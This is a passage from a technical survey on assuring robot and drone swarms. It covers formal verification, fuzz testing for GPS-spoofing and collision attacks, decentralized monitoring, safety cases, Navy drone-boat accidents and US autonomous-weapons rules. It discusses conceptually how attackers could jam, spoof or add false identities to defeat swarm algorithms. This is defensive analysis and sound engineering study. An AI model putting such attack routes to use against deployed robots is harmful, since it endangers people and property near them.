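| First robot flashes | 0 | 0.95 × 1.3 = 1.24, so it flashes too |

From then on the robots flash together. To prove that this always happens, the analysis follows ranges of clock values instead of single numbers. It divides time into short segments and calculates a set for each one that contains every value the clocks could have. If a range spans a threshold, the analysis follows both outcomes. The sets are slightly too large, so they can include values the real clocks never reach, but they always include every value the clocks do reach.

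The number of possible transitions in a model depends heavily on how the designer writes it. For eight robots, the most direct version had 58,728, and an equivalent version had 1,032. With further improvements, Schupp and colleagues showed in under four minutes of computation that 280 robots synchronize.

That result required exact starting values for all 280 clocks. With exact values, the swarm has essentially one possible run, so the proof adds little to a careful simulation. When each clock could start anywhere in a range only a hundredth of a cycle wide, the analysis still worked for two robots but did not finish within a minute for three. By then it had thousands of branches to follow, because the order in which the robots would flash was no longer certain. Nobody can start real robots with perfectly known clocks, so in practice the method worked for only two robots.

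### Comparing a model with real robots

Each method simplifies the robots in its own way, so agreement between several methods is better evidence than the result of any one. Abeywickrama and colleagues took what they call a corroborative approach to their five-robot cloakroom, comparing a formal model based on counts, a simple simulation, a detailed physics simulation, and the real robots.

They ran the simple simulation 1,000 times and the physics simulation ten times, for 200 seconds each. They averaged the results, sorted the probabilities into five levels, and used them to build models for PRISM. They then checked about 55 properties, including whether a robot ever enters the area in front of the fire exit, whether two robots share the buffer zone around it, and how time spent avoiding other robots compares with time spent working.

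Another requirement was that fewer than 10% of the robots stand still for more than ten seconds outside the delivery area. In a swarm of five, one robot doing so is enough to violate it. The model built from the simple simulation violated this requirement, but the trials with real robots tested only the fire-exit requirement.

All the methods showed the robots blocking the fire exit, but at different rates. In the model built from the simple simulation, a robot was in front of the exit in 14 of the 200 sampled states, compared with 46 in the model built from the physics simulation. The table compares average times per trial for the physics simulation and the real robots.

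| | Physics simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in front of the fire exit | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the buffer zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| One robot in the buffer zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

The swarm therefore looked worse as the tests became more realistic. Some of the difference may be chance, since the robots wander at random and there were only five real trials. The cameras also lost track of robots at times, once for almost 23 seconds. But all three figures rose, which suggests that the physics simulation leaves out something important. A designer who had used it to estimate how often two robots meet near the exit would have been wrong by a factor of four.

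Building formal models from simulation data keeps them close to the system but limits which failures they can be used to find. PRISM searches every run of the model, but the model is built from averages of past simulation runs. If no robot jammed its wheels or sent a false position in those simulations, the model contains no such event, and an exhaustive search won't find it. The approach is good at confirming a known kind of failure but can't predict how an attacker would cause a new one.

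### Random faults and deliberate attacks

The foraging model, the original alpha model, the flashing robots and the cloakroom have no hostile members. When a model does include faults, it matters whether they occur with fixed probabilities or at the worst possible time.

*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2019) extended probability checks to foraging swarms of any size. *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2020) added faults. The designer sets the probability that a robot is faulty and the probability of each fault in each situation. A check can then show, for example, whether the swarm recovers with a probability above 90%. The model considers the worst order in which the robots could act, but the faults remain random.

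Assigning probabilities to faults suits worn motors better than sabotage. If each of 12 robots independently has a 10% chance of being faulty, the chance that at least four are faulty is 2.6%, but an attacker who can take over four robots makes that outcome certain. The 2017 study of the alpha algorithm is more relevant here because it considers every possible timing and combination of the faults it models, including those an intelligent attacker would pick, without assigning them probabilities.

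But its robots can only do what is listed, which includes going the wrong way and miscounting their neighbours. A miscount can have the same effect as a lost message. The case has no bids to falsify and no Byzantine robots. A limit based on proportions also assumes an accurate count of the swarm's members. If three of 12 robots are hostile, the hostile share is 25%. If the attacker adds two false identities that the others count as members, the share rises to 5 out of 14, or 36%, which is above the level where the alpha algorithm failed.

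Some models put the opponent outside the swarm. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a swarm of unknown size that attacks a position defended by a robot cannon. The cannon can fire at a location occupied by robots, or use an electromagnetic pulse to stop any robot from moving there. The method checks whether the system can reach an unsafe state with any number of robots. A designer could similarly represent a jammer as an environment that may block any message at each step. The model would also need to include who can hear whom, because jamming R2 does far more harm than jamming R1.

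### Learned controllers

None of the cases above contains a learned controller, and one would probably be difficult to add with the methods used. Kouvaros and Lomuscio assume identical, fairly simple robots. An agent in MDGAM, the learned allocator described earlier, stores a message of 128 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, the agent could store 2¹²⁸ different messages, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, without counting positions or tasks.

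Programs can calculate limits on the output of one neural network for a given range of inputs. Tracking ranges of values, as in the hybrid analysis, is harder in a swarm because one robot's output becomes part of another's input, so the ranges can widen at every exchange. The hybrid analysis could not handle even three flashing robots with a single clock each once their starting values were uncertain.

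A designer can avoid modelling the network by assuming that at each step the robot may do anything its policy could output. A property that holds under this assumption holds for every policy, including one that is badly trained or that an attacker has altered. In CBAA, for example, two robots whose winning-bid lists match can't both hold room A, whatever bids their policies produced, because the highest bid wins and the rule for ties picks only one winner.

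A proof that lets agents choose freely can't show that any of them will search room B, because they could all follow policies that never bid for it. The door-lifting theorem by Mao and colleagues has the same limit. Designers still have to run a learned team to find out whether it makes good choices.

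## Testing, monitoring and assurance of real swarms

Suppose the three robots complete 500 simulated missions, each in a new random building, and never fail. If p is the true chance of failure, the chance of 500 clean missions in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.6%

If a team completes n test missions without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n when n is large. A team with a failure rate above the bound would fail at least once in more than 95% of such test series. Showing that fewer than one mission in 10,000 fails therefore takes about 30,000 clean missions, and real robots rarely get that many trials. Five clean trials, the number run in the cloakroom, would leave the bound at 45%.

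The calculation assumes that the missions are independent and that the robots will face the same mix of conditions in use as in the tests, but an attacker can choose other conditions. For example, the run in which one robot drives away from the alpha algorithm's swarm occurs about once in 26,000 random starts with ten robots, so there is a 98% chance that it won't occur in 500 random missions.

### Searching for failures

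Testers can also look for harmful conditions directly. Wei, Timmis and Alexander (2017), in *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, noted that people often consider swarms dependable, but that there was little evidence for this and little work on testing them. Several later tools use fuzz testing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs.

Fuzz testing normally favours inputs that make the program execute new parts of its code. *SWARMFLAWFINDER* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2022) explains why this doesn't work well for robots. A robot's control program repeats the same loop, so a few tests cover most of the code. The robot's behaviour changes because the numbers in the loop change, such as the angle at which an object approaches.

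SwarmFlawFinder therefore measures how the swarm behaves when "attack drones" fly near it but never ram it. It reruns the mission with changes and compares the drones' movements to estimate how much each attack drone influenced each member of the swarm. If the pattern of influence is new, the next test moves the attack drone only slightly, to explore similar situations; otherwise, it moves the attack drone much further. A mission counts as failed if a drone hits an obstacle or another member of the swarm, or if the mission takes about twice as long as usual.

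Jung and colleagues found 46 swarm algorithms with published code, of which only 26 would run. They excluded 22 of these because the drones didn't cooperate or the simulation couldn't include outside objects. The remaining four algorithms controlled between 4 and 15 drones. They tested each for 24 hours and found 42 flaws in total, all of which the developers confirmed. The failures were crashes between drones, crashes into obstacles, missions that stopped and missions that slowed down. Many failures shared a cause. In one algorithm, 1,554 failed runs included only 20 distinct failures, with six causes.

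One of the four, SocraticSwarm, uses bids to divide up a search, and its flaws match problems described earlier. It didn't exclude crashed drones from the bidding, so it could assign a task to one and wait forever for it to finish. Adding ten lines of code to take tasks back from crashed drones fixed this. The deadline for tasks held by working drones was also too long, so an attack drone could delay the search by keeping one drone from finishing its task. And nothing kept drones with no tasks left to bid for near the swarm, so some drifted off the map.

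Fixing one flaw can make another worse. In an algorithm that flies drones in formation, one fix made the leader wait for stragglers and another made all the drones avoid obstacles more actively. Each fix worked on its own, but together they often left the swarm stuck. Jung and colleagues had to weaken the avoidance settings before a further 24-hour search found no flaws.

That last result does not give a failure rate, because the 3/n rule needs missions drawn at random from the conditions the swarm will meet, and a guided search concentrates on unusual conditions. A designer needs random missions to estimate how often a team will fail in ordinary use, and guided searches to show whether somebody could make it fail.

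Other tools search for attacks that use false data. SwarmFuzz, by Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023), searches for cases where false GPS signals sent to one drone make a different drone leave its course. The number of pairs grows quickly with the size of the swarm, so the order in which the program tries them matters. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes two versions, tested on two widely used methods of steering a swarm. One uses a graph of which drones affect which to start with the pairs where influence is likely to be strongest. The other uses binary search to find a position error that causes a failure. Depending on the steering method, the false signals could make a drone hit an obstacle, collide with another drone, or stop making progress.

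*RSFuzz* (2024) guides its search by how close the swarm is to breaking set limits on its behaviour. Raven, the tool in *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems*, searches for false data that stays within normal sensor noise. It found five design flaws in two collision-avoidance algorithms, and a single false reading sometimes caused a collision. The tests used both simulations and small real drones.

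Most of this work concerns how robots move, not how they divide tasks. A search for failures in an auction would need its own measure of how close the team is to failing. In the running example, most patterns of lost messages still end with the full score of 23, so a search that recorded only success or failure would have little information to guide it. It could instead record how long R1 and R2 both head for room A, and favour the patterns that make this last longer.

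### Monitoring without a view of the whole group

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a property while the robots are working. In a decentralized team, each robot can check only its own records and the messages it has received. What these can establish depends on the property:

| Requirement | What local records can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| At most one robot in the buffer zone | A violation, if two robots detect each other there | Whether two others are there unseen |
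| Fewer than ten close encounters with people in 1,000 seconds, across the swarm | A violation, once the counts add up to ten | Whether the total is below ten, if some counts are missing |
| Fewer than 10% of robots standing still | An estimate from recent reports | The exact share at any one moment |
| Every room eventually searched | Success, once every room is on the list of finished tasks | Failure, because the search could still happen later |

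The encounter count is the easiest of these to share. Each robot keeps the highest count it has received from each teammate and adds these to its own. Counts only rise during the 1,000 seconds, so if the robots are honest, an old count can make the total too low but never too high, and the alarm may be late but never false. Suppose R1 has had four encounters and R2 and R3 have had three each. After the first round of messages, R3 has a total of six. After the second, R1's count reaches R3 through R2, which brings R3's total to ten, and R3 can raise the alarm.

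The number of robots standing still can fall as well as rise, which makes false alarms possible. If R1 reports that it is stuck and then frees itself just as R2 gets stuck, R3 may count both as stuck at once.

For the last requirement, a designer can set a deadline, such as 20 minutes. A monitor can then report a failure, but R3 still can't tell whether nobody searched room B or somebody did and the report got lost.

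Waiting longer reduces false alarms, and how much longer depends on the radio. Suppose a robot sends a heartbeat signal every second, 30% of the signals are lost, and its neighbour raises an alarm after k misses in a row. With independent losses, the number of false alarms per hour is

3,600 × 0.7 × 0.3ᵏ

This gives about six false alarms an hour for k = 5 and one every 67 hours for k = 10. With bursty losses, as in Lott and Honary's second model, the ten-second limit would produce 39 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one every 67 hours would require a limit of about 62 seconds, and a crashed robot would keep its claim on a room for that long.

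A hostile robot can hide a failure from these monitors by reporting that it has searched room B when it hasn't. It can also trigger a false alarm at any time by claiming ten encounters, which does more harm if the alarm makes the whole team stop.

### When every robot stops at once

A fallback is an action, such as stopping, landing or returning to base, that a robot takes when it detects a problem it can't solve. A fallback that is safe for one robot can be harmful when the whole team uses it at the same time.

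If each robot stops when it loses contact with all its neighbours, an attacker who jams R2 stops all three, and the team scores 0 instead of the 16 it would get by carrying on without contact. A third option is to assign each robot a room before the mission, for use only if contact fails. This would preserve the full score of 23, as long as all three robots still work and the team knows the rooms in advance.

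The clearest real case of drone boats stopping together comes from a US Navy exercise in May 2025. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post critical of the manufacturer Anduril, relays a Wall Street Journal account of it. As the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software, the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. They became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews worked until nine the next morning towing them to shore. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* gives the company's account that crews had to tow in several boats because of a software fault, and that Anduril fixed the fault before testing resumed.

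Reliability figures for single boats would not have predicted this. If each boat idled independently in 1% of launches, all 30 would almost never idle together. A fault in their common software could produce the same 1% rate for each boat, but it would idle all 30 at once whenever it occurred.

A stationary boat can also endanger the others. In July 2025, during another Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled, and a second hit its side and jumped over its deck while officials were trying to fix the software. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, according to Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) says the collision was apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind.

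Weeks earlier, a safety rule probably contributed to an accident. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces an account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. A support boat was towing a drone boat out to sea when an operator on the dock accidentally disabled the lock on the drone's autonomous mode. In that mode, the drone had to stay 80 metres from every other object, but it was tied to the boat towing it. It sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the support boat, whose captain had no way to take control. Another crew rescued the captain. Engineers later added a physical button to prevent such accidental commands.

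A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software. None of these reports describes a failed auction or a disputed task. According to Manson, the programme's creators were not yet comfortable sending the boats into situations where they had to coordinate with other vehicles.

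### Building a safety argument with AERoS

Tests, monitors and fallbacks each cover part of the risk. Abeywickrama and colleagues developed AERoS, a process for organising such evidence about emergent behaviour into a safety case, which is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They adapted it from AMLAS, guidance for systems that contain machine learning. AERoS has six stages, and designers return to an earlier one if a check fails.

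The cloakroom's 10% limit on robots standing still outside the delivery area shows how it works.

1. **Scope.** Designers describe the building, the robots and the possible hazards. Here the hazard is that robots block important routes. The robots know only what their own sensors and nearby teammates tell them.
2. **Requirements.** Designers turn the hazard into the 10% limit and write versions for faulty swarms. For example, the number of stationary robots may rise by less than 10% when half the swarm has motor faults in half its wheels. Another version allows up to 20% to be stationary. A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the researchers checked nearly all of them in a 3D simulation of their laboratory.
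3. **Data.** Designers decide what the tests must measure and under which conditions. The simulations must include complete communication faults, cover each type of fault fairly, and use every test environment equally often.
4. **Behaviour.** Designers write the rules for individual robots, test the swarm they produce, and record how the rules are supposed to meet the requirements.
5. **Verification.** A probabilistic model estimates how long robots stay in each state, and monitors note when a robot stops and for how long. For the versions with motor faults, Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest simulation or physical tests, because a faulty wheel is hard to model formally.
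6. **Deployment.** Designers list the differences they expect between the tests and real use, then try the swarm in a controlled storage area away from emergency services.

Each stage adds a claim and its evidence to the safety case. For this requirement, the case would currently fail at stage 5, because the model built from the simple cloakroom simulation broke the limit and the trials with real robots did not test it.

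The 10% limit is also much stricter for small swarms. A swarm of ten can't have one robot standing still, while a swarm of a hundred can have nine. If each robot were stationary 5% of the time, independently of the others, a swarm of ten would break the limit 40% of the time and a swarm of a hundred about 3% of the time. Robots that block each other don't stop independently, so the real figure for a large swarm could be much higher.

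AERoS also requires that operators can shut down the entire swarm in an emergency during the final tests. A shutdown could create the hazard that the 10% limit is meant to prevent. Judging by the trials with real robots, a shutdown at a random moment would leave a robot blocking the fire exit more than a third of the time. A safer command would have the robots clear the exit before they stop.

Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet taken any one system through the whole process. Their example requirements cover breakdowns rather than attacks. One deals with complete communication failure in 10% of the swarm, but a jammer could cut off every robot or target the few that link the rest together. The process could include requirements for attacks, though someone would first have to decide what an attacker can do.

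### What fielded drone teams do

As of late 2026, companies that make software for drone teams say that people still choose or approve the targets. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe operations in Ukraine in which software helps determine which drone is best placed to continue a mission, given its location, payload and chances of survival. An operator confirms the target and decides whether to attack. Fink and Westlake write that the drones can still divide tasks when GPS is jammed or communications are disrupted. They help develop such a system, made by the company Swarmer, so their account is not independent.

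Some drones that look like a self-organising team have very little to decide. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article by Manson, describes a demonstration by the company Auterion in Maryland. The operator picked five points on the image of a tank and pressed a button. Five drones then flew the last 200 metres without further instructions, each locked onto its own point, and would have followed the tank if it had moved. According to the article, Auterion's drones in Ukraine act autonomously but one at a time.

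Most drones in the war have far less autonomy. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a typical strike with one drone takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. Most drones also need a continuous link to an operator and fall or drift off course when they lose it. CSIS considers Russia's V2U drone the closest to full autonomy but says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike.

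Human approval has already caught serious mistakes. In June 2026, the Pentagon tested whether drone swarms from several companies could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. According to InternetUA, some drones proposed attacking white civilian pickup trucks parked outside the permitted area, and human commanders rejected the targets. A defence official thought the drones were relying on earlier training to recognise a different white pickup in the desert. If the drones had been free to act without approval, even a perfect allocator would have assigned them false tasks.

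The public evidence is mostly company figures, demonstrations and press reports of accidents. Fink and Westlake write that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, and Auterion's chief executive claims 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine. These figures show heavy use, but they don't include how often two drones went for the same target or a task was dropped. Without a count of failures, even 100,000 missions can't provide an upper bound on the failure rate like the 0.6% from 500 clean runs.

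### Official testing rules

The main US rules for such weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic tests. These must provide enough confidence that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Random simulations alone can't provide that confidence, for the reasons given above, but guided searches come closer. The directive also requires a weapon to stop or ask an operator if it can't finish an attack within the intended time and area.

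The directive also requires the military services to test changes made after the first operational tests, and to watch for changes in design or surroundings that call for further testing. Adding drones to a swarm could be such a change, since swarms of different sizes can fail in different ways.

The directive's policy section does not mention swarms or set separate tests for group behaviour, such as a limit on how often two drones may take the same target. Its general duties can still cover a group if officials treat the group as one weapon system. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to a team of rescue robots.

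Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons must be tested but are exempt from this review. The exemption would probably cover drones that attack only targets chosen by an operator, but it does not cover weapons with a mode meant to choose and attack targets without an operator.

CSIS points out that officials still apply the definition of an autonomous weapon to the individual drone or missile. It wants the definition to include the software that assigns targets and directs the drones. That software would then also have to be tested against adaptive adversaries.

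The rules are due to change. As of March 2026, they had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days, by early September, and yearly reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending and argued for tighter definitions rather than a complete rewrite.
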